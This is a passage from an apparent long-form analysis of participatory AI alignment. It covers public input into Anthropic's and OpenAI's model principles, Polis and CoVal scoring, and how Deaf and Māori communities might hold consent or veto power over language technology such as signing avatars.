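*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tasks. According to Longterm Wiki, the reduction in bias was most notable for disability status and physical appearance. That fits the public's interest in accessibility, but the two sets of principles differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which principle was responsible. The bias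 test consists of written questions about people from different social groups, so a good score doesn't show that a model can understand a signer or identify when a patient needs an interpreter. Still, the result answers the objection that asking the public would make a worse model because the rules would come from amateurs.

Anthropic used at least one principle from this research in its commercial models. In the model card, which described the Claude 3 models at their release in March 2024, it reported adding a principle that encourages respect for disability rights. Few developers can trace a rule in their products back to a public vote. But in January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution about Claude's character and values, and described feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no new public vote.

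The research survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds clear evidence that major AI companies have explored democratic methods of alignment, but concludes that nobody seems to have meaningfully adopted them. The disability principle is a small exception.

### Agreement in every group

A simple count of votes would let a large majority write the whole constitution. Polis offers an alternative. It sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted on all the statements, and then gives each statement a group-informed consensus score, which multiplies one fraction for each group:

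score = (1 + A₁)/(2 + N₁) × (1 + A₂)/(2 + N₂) × …

Here A₁ is the number of people in the first group who agreed with the statement, N₁ is the number in that group who voted on it, and so on for the other groups. The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. If only one member of a group votes and that person disagrees, the group's fraction is 1/3 instead of 0.

In a hypothetical vote of 1,000 people on whether hospitals may use signing avatars, 90 per cent of the 950 hearing people agree, but only 20 per cent of the 50 signers do. In total, 865 people (855 + 10), or 86.5 per cent, are in favour. If Polis treats the signers as a separate group, the statement's score is 856/952 × 11/52, or about 0.19. A rival statement that 70 per cent of each group supports would score about 0.48 and rank well above it, despite having less support overall. Each group contributes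 one fraction to the score whatever its size, so a group of 50 can push a statement down the ranking even when 855 other people support it.

This protection only works if the software detects the 50 as a group. Polis groups people only by their votes, and signers probably vote much like everyone else on statements about politeness, honesty or politics. One statement about avatars won't set them apart. Suppose Polis divides the 1,000 people into two groups of 500 along political lines, and all the signers are in one of them. The score is then 451/502 × 416/502, or about 0.74, and the signers' objection has little effect on it.

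An organiser could fix this by asking participants whether they sign and calculating the fraction for signers directly. The number of groups then has to stay the same for every statement, because each extra group multiplies the score by another fraction below one. But no formula can make up for missing signers, and a random sample of 1,000 Americans would include only one or two.

### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

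OpenAI ran pilot studies for the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said that the studies had directly informed some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people for the larger study, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). They lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50, and about a third lived in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

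Participants compared answers instead of reading the Spec. OpenAI chose prompts that reasonable people might disagree about and generated four answers to each. Three were meant to represent different opinions about the ideal response, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants each ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and gave reasons. They also rated criteria that OpenAI had written for a good answer, and could write their own.

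To check whether these preferences matched the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, a typical participant and the ranker agreed on the order of about five of the six pairs that four answers make, whereas a random ranking would match on three on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

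The 80 per cent measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, which participants had not been asked to read, so it does not establish public approval of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation and could have made agreement with the Spec look higher than it is. The prompts also came from topics already in the Spec, so ranking four prepared answers would probably not have revealed anything that mattered to participants but was missing from it.

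OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept the ones that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this preference. But a researcher can't read a million people's responses, so OpenAI expects the automated version to scale better.

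### What OpenAI did with the proposals

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals against safety policy, products already in development, and risks that the survey could not measure. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, including a particular politician or party.

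Many participants also wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

The adopted change clarified a rule that OpenAI already had. Where participants wanted something the Spec did not allow, OpenAI rejected or deferred the request. Its caution is defensible, because participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to think about how a million tailored political messages could affect an election. But that is a weakness of the survey's design, and OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked again.

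OpenAI writes that a key goal of the work was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models' behaviour. It admits that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy, since people find those parts harder to interpret. It also admits that it did not check the final proposals with participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. The second problem is more serious, because OpenAI can publish the steps of an automated process, but it can't say that participants support a rule if nobody asked them about it.

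For a later study, 685 of the original participants returned to rank new answers, so OpenAI could have shown them the sentence on political content and asked whether it was what they had in mind.

The Swiss developers of an open language model, *Apertus* (2025), worked in the opposite order. They drafted a charter of 11 articles for controversial topics, based on Swiss and global constitutional norms, then surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed with it, and used it in training. Respondents therefore judged the charter's values directly, which OpenAI's participants never did with the Spec's. The drawback is that people readily agree with broad principles. Few would object to an article about fair and constructive group decisions, and support for it gives little guidance on what the model should do when a group is divided.

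Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final text, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public feedback is one of several regular sources of changes. OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training may lag behind the text. So an approved change can take time to affect what users see.

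In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them philosophically and practically similar, although many passages had been moved and reworded. A modest clarification like the one on political content may well have survived in substance, but the documents' general similarity can't establish that. Participants would have to trace one sentence through several versions to find out what became of their contribution.

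### What averaging does to a lone signer

In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset built from criteria that participants had written and rated. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026, *CoVal*) removed unusable material and kept 986 prompts, with an average of about 15 criteria each. Participants had rated the criteria from −10 to 10, using positive numbers for what an answer should do and negative numbers for what it should avoid. In the full version of the dataset, an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it.

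The results for a small minority depend on who wrote the criterion. Suppose 17 people, about the average number for a prompt, rate the criterion "recommend a human interpreter for medical appointments". One sign language user gives it 10, and the other 16 people, who think interpreters are expensive, give it −1. The average is about −0.35, so a model loses points for recommending an interpreter even though the signer's rating is ten times as strong as anyone else's.

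If the signer writes the same criterion herself, nobody else sees it. Her rating of 10 has a weight of 10 × 1 = 10. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has the same weight, because the average is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. The full dataset therefore gives one person a surprising amount of weight, provided she thinks of the criterion and writes it down.

That weight can disappear in the shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps at most four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes requests to point out patriarchal power dynamics and to explain the Islamic context. The core version includes only a request to mention gender equality and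 leaves out religion. A developer who trains on the core version gets clearer instructions but can no longer see what people disagreed about.

Cleaning the data could also remove signers' contributions. Language models discarded ambiguous or unclear criteria, which Deaf participants writing in a second language are more likely to produce. Kamikubo and colleagues went back to recorded signing to recover the meaning, which researchers can't do when they have only typed answers.

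In the follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When CoVal scored one answer above another, individual participants agreed a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75 per cent of pairs, as one would expect when people disagree.

### Personal settings and group weights

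Some researchers doubt that one set of rules can suit everybody. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about chatbots, and concludes that the pursuit of a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". It suggests that developers might personalise their models' answers. OpenAI also mentions the possibility of several sets of defaults that reflect different values.

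Personal settings would solve some of the disputes among signers. One person could choose a regional variant for an avatar and another could slow the avatar down, without imposing either choice on anyone else. But a patient can't keep her hospital's interpreters by changing a setting on her phone, and a signer who turns off a translation feature doesn't remove her videos from the data that trained it.

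When one decision has to apply to everyone, a developer could give some groups more weight. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat the control of AI as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. They think each group's weight may need to change between stages of development, and that people should set the weights democratically, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice. Signers might then have a lot of weight in a company's choice of sign-language data but very little in its choice of a chatbot's tone.

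Having a council set the weights prevents the developer from choosing the ones that give it the answer it wants. But it also moves the original problem to the council. If the council represents the general public, it may include no sign language users, and a hearing majority would decide how much signers should count.

### Panels from one community

Another option is to recruit only from groups whose views a general sample would miss. Google DeepMind did this in its STELA project, published in 2024. Researchers discussed sample chatbot answers with members of four historically under-represented groups in the United States and used the discussions to develop rules. The project was small; *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reports 44 participants. Like a deliberative poll, it involved discussion, but it did not try to represent the whole country.

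Forty-four people in four groups is an average of eleven per group. Eleven people are too few to estimate what percentage of a community holds an opinion, since the margin of error would be about 30 points either way, but they are much more useful for finding out that the opinion exists. Suppose a fifth of signers have a particular worry about avatars, such as that an avatar might copy the face of someone they know. The chance that at least one of eleven randomly chosen signers has the worry is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 per cent. In a random sample of 1,000 Americans, of whom 0.15 per cent sign, the chance of including a signer with that worry is about 26 per cent. A developer looking for problems it has not thought of would therefore do better with a panel of eleven signers.

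In practice the eleven would not be chosen at random, and if they all came from one university they might all miss the same thing. A panel of signers would need to include people who learned to sign late, Black ASL signers and people from places with few interpreters, as well as the researchers and association members whom developers usually find first. The organisers should also publish disagreements within the panel. Otherwise "what Deaf people want" could become a group average, with the same problems as CoVal-core.

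The methods that Anthropic and OpenAI used would also work with such a panel. Anthropic writes that Collective Constitutional AI can tailor models to the needs of specific communities. Deaf organisers could record each statement in ASL and let participants respond with new statements by video, so that others could vote on them without reading English. With 200 signers and enough statements about sign language, Polis might find real opinion groups, perhaps dividing people who have interpreters from those who don't.

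A panel from one community has less authority on questions that affect everyone. Signers have no special claim to decide how a chatbot handles erotica or political persuasion, and OpenAI was right to ask a wider public about those topics. Hearing relatives and hospital staff also have a stake in signing avatars, and a developer could consult them separately.

### Where panels meet the six conditions

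The Deaf record gave six conditions for a developer that cites participation. The two kinds of panel compare as follows.

| Condition | Cross-section of the public | Panel of signers |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Partly met by Anthropic, whose participants could add statements, but not by OpenAI, which chose the prompts | Met if signers choose the topics |
| Asking early | Not met, since the companies had already built chatbots | Met if the panel starts before the product does |
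| Taking part in one's own language | Not met for signers | Met if the panel works in sign language |
| Sharing burdens and gains | Light burden for each person, but no share in the product | Heavier burden on fewer people, who need payment |
| Consent to the use of data | Covers participants' own answers | Covers participants' own answers |
| Power to refuse | Not met | Not met |

Bachmann and colleagues list the decisions that come before a model's final training, starting with whether to build the system at all, then how to collect data, who labels it and what the system's goal should be. A panel on a chatbot's principles comes after nearly all of these. But a company could convene a panel of signers at the first decision and ask whether they want an avatar or would rather the money be spent on something else.

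Like an advisory committee, a panel can't consent for the people whose videos are in a training set, and its refusal doesn't bind the company. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* criticizes earlier participation projects for letting people provide input without giving them power over a model's final configuration. If all eleven members of a signing panel opposed the use of avatars in hospitals, the company would have strong evidence against its plan, but it could still sell the avatar unless it had promised to follow the result.

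## Community consent and veto

A veto would let signers stop a hospital from using a signing avatar, while a panel could only advise against it. A veto would also let some people keep a tool from others who want it, so it matters who can refuse what.

### The parts of a veto

Suppose a Deaf association and an avatar company sign a contract that says only "the Deaf community may veto the product". The company could later argue that the association is not the Deaf community, or that the hospital version is a different product. For the veto to be usable, the contract has to specify in advance who can exercise it and which versions of the product it covers.

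A community veto first needs a named holder, such as the association, a council that signers elect, or the people in the recordings. Naming several holders includes more people but lets fewer proposals through. If each of k bodies independently refuses a proposal with probability p, all of them approve it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10 per cent, a single body approves 90 per cent of proposals, but ten bodies all approve only about 35 per cent. Real bodies talk to each other, so the true figure would differ, but every extra holder still adds a chance of refusal.

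The contract also has to say what a refusal covers.

| Veto over | What a refusal stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training on a particular set of recordings | The same product, built from other recordings |
| Research | A study, or recruitment for it | Similar studies elsewhere |
| A product | Release of the avatar | Research and data collection |
| One use | The avatar in medical appointments | The avatar at railway stations |

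Timing affects how freely the association can decide. A refusal costs the company very little before anyone has collected data, but the week before launch it could cost the whole investment, and the association would face far more pressure to agree. An early decision isn't enough on its own, because nobody can judge an avatar's signing before it exists. The contract could require separate approval for the data, the release and each new use.

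A veto process also needs a rule for when the association doesn't reply. If no reply within 60 days counts as agreement, the company can get consent by sending a long technical file to an office with two employees and waiting. If silence counts as refusal, the association can block a product without giving a reason. One compromise is to start the 60 days only after the company has explained the product in sign language and paid for the association's time, and then to treat silence as agreement to a short trial.

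Consent also needs a way to end. A six-month approval expires by itself, but an open-ended one lasts until somebody makes the effort to withdraw it. Withdrawal can stop new training and new versions even where the company can't undo what a model has already learned. Hospitals would need some notice so that patients still have either an avatar or an interpreter.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the refusal. A company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. A contract allows the association to sue, if it can afford to. A law can make a regulator responsible for enforcement. Enforcement is cheapest for a group that holds something the developer needs, because the group can withhold it.

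### Consulting, opting out and refusing

A duty to consult, such as the one in the UN disability convention, leaves the decision-maker free to go ahead after listening.

An individual's right to opt out protects that person's recordings but not the shared language. Suppose 2,000 sign language users have contributed equal amounts of video to a training set, and 100 of them withdraw. The company loses 5 per cent of its data and still builds a model that affects the language of all 2,000. If the signers' association held a veto over the dataset, it could stop the project by refusing consent.

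However, the association's agreement shouldn't restore the 100 people's videos to the dataset. *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* (2021) describes signing recordings as highly personal and distinguishes between the people who contribute data, those who collect or own it, and those who use it. A dataset should therefore need approval both from each person recorded and from a body that can speak for the community.

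A veto also gives only the power to refuse. An association can block an avatar but can't make the company build the dictionary its members would prefer, though it can use the threat of refusal to bargain for one.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The best-known attempt to give communities this kind of power is in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 applies a similar rule to projects, such as mines and dams, that affect their lands, territories and other resources. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated the people deciding, prior if they decide before the project starts,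 and informed if they understand what it will do.

Governments and Indigenous advocates disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The words "in order to obtain" can mean that a state must sincerely seek consent, or that it must get consent before proceeding. When the United States endorsed the declaration in 2010, it said it understood the phrase to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, had written in 2009 that Article 19 creates no general veto and makes consent the aim of consultation. But he added that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against proceeding without consent, which can become a prohibition.

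Courts have sometimes required more than consultation. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname had to consult the Saramaka people and obtain their consent for large projects that would have a major impact on their territory.

The declaration's wording supports Anaya's graded reading. The drafters flatly prohibited relocation without consent in Article 10 but wrote no such prohibition in Articles 19 and 32. Still, a state that goes ahead after every refusal isn't seeking consent in any ordinary sense. If a refusal can never change the result, the consultation is what Arnstein called tokenism.

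Articles 31 and 11 of the declaration apply to language data more directly than the article about mines and dams. Article 31, which Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* quotes, gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions. Article 11 calls for redress when others have taken cultural or intellectual property without consent. But the declaration is not a binding treaty, and it places these duties on states, so it does not require redress from a company that scrapes recordings of an Indigenous language from the web without consent.

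### How Te Hiku Media controls its recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has acted without waiting for states. It was founded in 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes. In 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed resolutions that led to its digital development. It later digitised thousands of hours of audio, found that transcribing native speakers by hand was slow, and won funding in 2018 to teach computers Māori. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licences are named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship.

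Anyone who wants to use Te Hiku Media's speech tools through its programming interface must sign a legally binding licence. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the licence prohibits surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about themselves. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains that the tools are not open to all because many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so opening everything would mostly help outsiders. Users keep guardianship of the data they submit.

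The pronunciation app Rongo processes recordings on the user's phone and sends Te Hiku Media only those the user chooses to share. A user who shares a recording makes Te Hiku its guardian and lets it use the recording to improve its models, in keeping with Māori values and for the benefit of the language. The licence doesn't set out a way to take a recording back, so it is stronger on collective control than on individual withdrawal.

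Under these terms Te Hiku has built a transcription tool, the pronunciation app, a synthetic voice and a speech-recognition model. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the recognition model's training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, while its word error rate, the proportion of words it gets wrong, fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The model's design also changed, so the extra data does not account for all of the improvement.

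They also describe a new version of the model that engineers had trained to cope better when one speaker takes over from another. Its error rate improved, but many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new version no longer handled this reliably. It turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Te Hiku's language specialists judged this unacceptable to the tribes the model was for, and the team held back the release. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of recordings with many regional variants and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that mixed the two languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further, and the team released the model.

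The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense, but the specialists did not delay the release over this because the sentence was grammatical with either word. A veto holder that can tell a serious fault from a tolerable one blocks much less than its critics fear. This account comes from Te Hiku's own staff, and the specialists worked for the same organisation as the engineers, which made agreement easier. An outside company would have had more reason to argue that a lower error rate was good enough.

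A group at the University of Waikato is trying something similar with a single dialect. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports that Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice from less than eight hours of recordings by one speaker, Ngaringa Katipa, who agreed to the work and was paid for it. In standard intellectual-property terms the voice belongs to Katipa, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. He has therefore not released it publicly and is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three tribes. Google helped fund the work without setting conditions or taking a share of the ownership, which makes it easier to regard the tribes' eventual decision as freely made.

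Both projects are limited because a licence binds only those who sign it. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective rights, so Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best line of defence. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech-recognition model, without needing Te Hiku's archive. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori from the web, more than three times what Te Hiku's first model had used.

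### When a city council has to approve

Some American cities and counties have laws controlling which surveillance technology their police may buy, and a vendor can't avoid these laws by getting its data elsewhere. The American Civil Liberties Union began campaigning for them in 2016, the year Santa Clara County in California passed one, and more than twenty places now have them. Under a typical law, the police must publish a description of the technology and a policy for using it, and the elected council must approve both at a public meeting before the police acquire it. The police then report on its use every year, and the council can withdraw its approval. Some laws also let residents sue.

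Outright refusals seem to be rare, although nobody appears to publish a national count. In 2023 San Diego's privacy advisory board urged the council to reject a police plan for streetlight cameras and licence-plate readers, but the council approved the plan. Refusals are a poor measure of a veto's effect because police departments may drop or narrow a plan they expect to be rejected. San Francisco's 2019 law also ruled out one technology in advance by banning city agencies from using facial recognition.

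These laws have most of the parts of a workable veto: they name who holds it, define what it covers, require a decision before purchase and a review each year, and sometimes let people go to court. But the council that holds the veto represents the whole city, and the people whom police watch most closely may be a small minority of its voters. The council can approve a camera network over their objections. Voters can also weaken the law. In 2024 San Franciscans passed a measure that lets the police start using a new technology and submit a policy for it within a year, so they no longer have to wait for the city's decision.

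A Deaf association with a similar power over a hospital's avatar would, by contrast, answer to its Deaf members rather than to all of the hospital's patients. That would protect signers from being outvoted, but giving the association this power needs a separate justification.

### Terms of reference for signing communities

One possible justification comes from Indigenous research ethics. In *Research Ethics in Sign Language Communities*, Harris, Holmes and Mertens (2009) argued that professional codes of ethics did not address culture, and proposed the Sign Language Communities' Terms of Reference. They adapted these from the Indigenous Terms of Reference, which Osborne and McPhee presented at a UNESCO conference in 2000.

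*Building a Database while Considering Research Ethics in Sign Language Communities* (Hochgesang, Villanueva and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the six principles. Under these, authority over meanings and knowledge within the community rests with its members. Researchers should fully consider what members value, take account of their worldviews in all dealings that affect them, and recognise that they live in diverse ways. The community's views should count in any evaluation of whether researchers have followed the principles. Researchers should negotiate with signing groups about how to set priorities.

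The principle about authority comes close to a veto, but none of the six principles covers what happens if a community refuses. They don't specify who would hold a veto, and they include no deadline or penalty. They therefore guide conscientious researchers but don't constrain others.

Hochgesang and colleagues were building a database of standard English labels for ASL signs, and planned to survey signers with different backgrounds about which labels to use. The researchers would make the final decisions for their own part of the database, but they designed it so that other groups could keep their own labels and see everyone else's without altering them. Nobody needed a veto over the labels, because no group could impose its choice on another. Separate versions are better than a veto where they are possible, but some decisions, such as how to spend a hospital's interpreting budget, can't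 be split this way.

The other project predates the terms, but Julie Hochgesang, who is Deaf, later judged it by them. *Ethics of researching signed languages* (Hochgesang, 2015) describes a digital dictionary of Kenyan Sign Language that American volunteers began in 2001. A hearing volunteer who had spent a year in Kenya wrote the first word list. Two Deaf Kenyans later added signs, such as a second sign for "new", and phrases that Deaf people actually used. Yet most of the explanations were in written English, which many Deaf Kenyans could not read well, and few Deaf schools gave children regular access to a computer. The volunteers had not consulted the wider Deaf community at the start. When the project ended, they left the discs with the national association and a university research project, so Deaf Kenyans gained control over the dictionary's future after others had made most of the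 basic choices.

It was unclear whether signing communities had endorsed the terms themselves. On their website, Heidi, Raychelle and Donna, as the three authors call themselves there, wrote that they should not be the ones to decide what is right in research, and invited signing communities to change the principles by commenting. Comments are a limited way to consult a community about who has authority over it, and the promised ASL translation of the paper was not yet available. But the three also recalled an academic reviewer who had called the paper "too anti-hearing", so they had little reason to expect the research establishment to set up a better process.

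### How far the Indigenous comparison holds

Some scholars think signers have a claim of their own. In 2007, Batterbury, Ladd and Gulliver called them "Sign Language Peoples" and compared them with Indigenous minorities. According to LifeinLINCS, a Heriot-Watt University blog, the three scholars want any research with the Deaf community to be Deaf-led.

Governments and schools suppressed both Māori and sign languages, and outsiders now build language technology from what survived. A mistake can spread quickly through languages this small, and individual consent can't prevent that.

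Signing communities differ greatly from Māori tribes, however. Māori tribes have genealogies, ancestral lands and institutions that can negotiate with a government. They can also appeal to the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, which upholds Māori authority over treasures, and New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a treasure. Signers have no territory or treaty. Most deaf children have hearing parents, so descent doesn't settle who belongs. Even the number of members can be uncertain. Hochgesang cites estimates of Kenya's deaf population ranging from 220,000 to about 600,000.

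Kenya also shows that a community doesn't need ancestral land. Before the 1960s, most deaf Kenyans lived apart from one another in their villages, and many probably never met another deaf person. Schools for the deaf brought them together, a shared language developed, and graduates gathered in the cities. In the 1980s, with encouragement from Deaf Swedes, they founded a national association. The association can negotiate and sign contracts, which is most of what a veto holder has to do.

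So the comparison fails for the UN declaration, which gives sign language users a right to free, prior and informed consent only if they are also Indigenous, as Deaf Māori are. It holds much better for Te Hiku's licences, which rely on contract and control of an archive. About 84 per cent of the five tribes' members live outside the region anyway. A Deaf association or university with a good collection of recordings could attach similar conditions now if the people in the recordings agreed.

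A Deaf association can't base a claim to a veto on sovereignty, because it has no general right to govern everyone who signs. The claim has to rest on what a decision does to signers, such as removing the interpreters they depend on, and the veto should cover only decisions with such effects.

### Refusing without a legal right

Deaf people already refuse in ways that need no contract. The Reddit forum r/deaf banned posts proposing technology to "help" deaf people. Tang and Piper report that the forum's key concern was a fundamental lack of understanding of deaf communities, and they cite the announcement of a "total ban on research".

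A ban like this can be very effective within its limits. It spares members from explaining again why gloves can't translate ASL, and it stops inventors from presenting a few polite replies as community support. Researchers who recruit online also lose an easy source of participants. Hochgesang and colleagues describe the same pattern on a larger scale, where researchers who ignore the culture sometimes harm the community, and people then become reluctant to work with any researchers.

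But the forum's moderators control only the forum. A company can recruit elsewhere, use videos it already has, or build the product without asking any signers. The refusal may do the most harm to researchers who did want to ask, including Deaf ones. A student who needs 20 signers to test an avatar loses more than a company with its own Deaf staff. The moderators also do not speak for every deaf person, and some members might have liked to take part. The refusal seems an entirely reasonable way to protect a meeting place, but a developer can learn very little from it about whether signers elsewhere would accept a given tool.

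### A few people blocking what others want

Suppose a Deaf association's board votes five to four against a signing avatar that thousands of signers in districts without interpreters wanted. Five people have then decided for all of them. Refusing the avatar may not be the cautious choice for a patient who never gets an interpreter, even if it looks like one.

A defender of the veto can reply that a handful of people also make a company's decisions, and signers can't vote them out. But that only shows that both arrangements need limits. It would help to confine the veto to uses that people can't avoid and let individuals choose a tool for themselves. The association could also have to poll its members, including those in remote districts, before a refusal takes effect. If two-thirds of the people who would use the avatar want it, the board should at least have to explain why it thinks they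 are mistaken about their own interests.

### Capture by the association

A group that holds a veto can use it to serve its own interests. A company might offer an association a share of its revenue in return for approval, or an association with close ties to interpreters might refuse every avatar, good or bad. Even an honest group can become a gatekeeper. The licence for Te Hiku Media's transcription tool prohibits any attempt to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models, and Te Hiku reserves the right to change the terms as it sees fit. The five tribes have good reason to keep large companies out, but the language belongs to other tribes too, and the same rule could restrict them.

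Paying the holder for its time whether it approves or refuses reduces the temptation, as does publishing votes and financial interests and giving seats to signers who don't belong to the association. Keegan prefers to spread the power out by giving each tribe that wants one its own language model. That suits dialects well, but in a national hospital service it would multiply the number of vetoes. Ten holders who each refuse only one proposal in ten would together block most proposals.

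### Developers who go elsewhere

A company that is refused in one country can train on another country's signers, or use whatever is online without asking the community. The British Deaf Association believes AI signing can't be stopped, based on this kind of reasoning. This has already happened with Māori, which ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity write fluently in its standard form without permission from anyone at Te Hiku.

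A community's refusal still has force when the developer needs something it can't copy. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* describes chatbots that use the standard language of schools and television, whereas Keegan and Eng's text-to-speech voice speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, with rare words that a Māori linguist chose for the recordings. This leverage weakens as more good data becomes available online, and sign-language models trained on more than 100,000 hours of data suggest that it has already weakened.

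A veto over an AI system's use lasts longer than a veto over its development. The American surveillance laws bind the police department, so they apply wherever the vendor is and however it trained its model. Similarly, a veto over what a hospital in Leeds uses with its Deaf patients would still hold if the company moved its engineers abroad. If an association can realistically win only one kind of veto, a veto over use is the one to ask for.

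### Data that somebody has already copied

A community may need the developer's cooperation to withdraw recordings that have already been used to train a model. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*, asked for Whisper to be retrained without Māori and for Māori people to help decide how others could use their data. The reply was that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because only OpenAI had the training data.

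The person replying suggested a workaround. Whisper predicts the language of a recording before transcribing it, and a user can set the probability of Māori to zero so that the model never selects Māori as the transcript's language. This blocks the output but doesn't remove anything the model learned. It also depends on everyone who downloads Whisper choosing to apply it, and it would take a working tool away from Māori speakers who use it.

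Another participant in the discussion, mahelona, wanted something more modest: to know what data a model had used, where it came from and how it had been obtained. That should come first, because people can't refuse a use they don't know about or claim compensation for it. Even after its recordings have been copied, a community can still refuse new recordings or a new product based on the old ones, and a law could require payment for past use or deletion of the original files. The developer can also leave the disputed data out of each new version of a model.

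### Narrower vetoes

Most of these objections apply to a veto over everything. A narrower veto could cover only the replacement of human interpreters, not optional tools. Signers could download any app, and patients with no interpreter could use an avatar, but a hospital would need the association's agreement before it cut the interpreting that Deaf patients already receive.

Replacement can happen gradually, so the rule needs a measurable trigger. A hospital might keep its interpreters officially available while staff steer patients towards the screen and the budget shrinks each year. Suppose Deaf patients had an interpreter at 800 of 1,000 appointments last year. The veto could apply if the share falls below that 80 per cent for any reason other than patients' own choices, or whenever the hospital refuses a patient's request for an interpreter and offers the avatar instead.

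A veto can also delay a decision without ending it. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without its consent. An association that could delay an avatar for six months would have time to test it, publish the failures and ask its members what they think, and no small group could block the avatar for good. Many companies would probably fix a fault to avoid the wait. But six months is a long time for a patient who has nothing else, so the delay should end if the association isn't using it.

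Another option is to let the association refuse but allow a hospital to override the refusal by publishing its reasons. This resembles consultation, since the hospital can still get its way, but how closely depends on who can override and how easily. If the manager who signed the avatar contract can do it by writing a paragraph about efficiency, the association has only an advisory role. The association has considerably more power if the hospital's full board must vote in public, answer each objection in sign language and in print, and vote again after a year to keep the approval in force.

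## Whether the input changes the decision

A Deaf association with a veto can stop a hospital from using a sign-language avatar. Most developers give people less power than this, asking for their views and then making the decision themselves. Some people value being heard even when it changes nothing, so a consultation can feel fair to all its participants without affecting the decision.

### Having a say and having an effect

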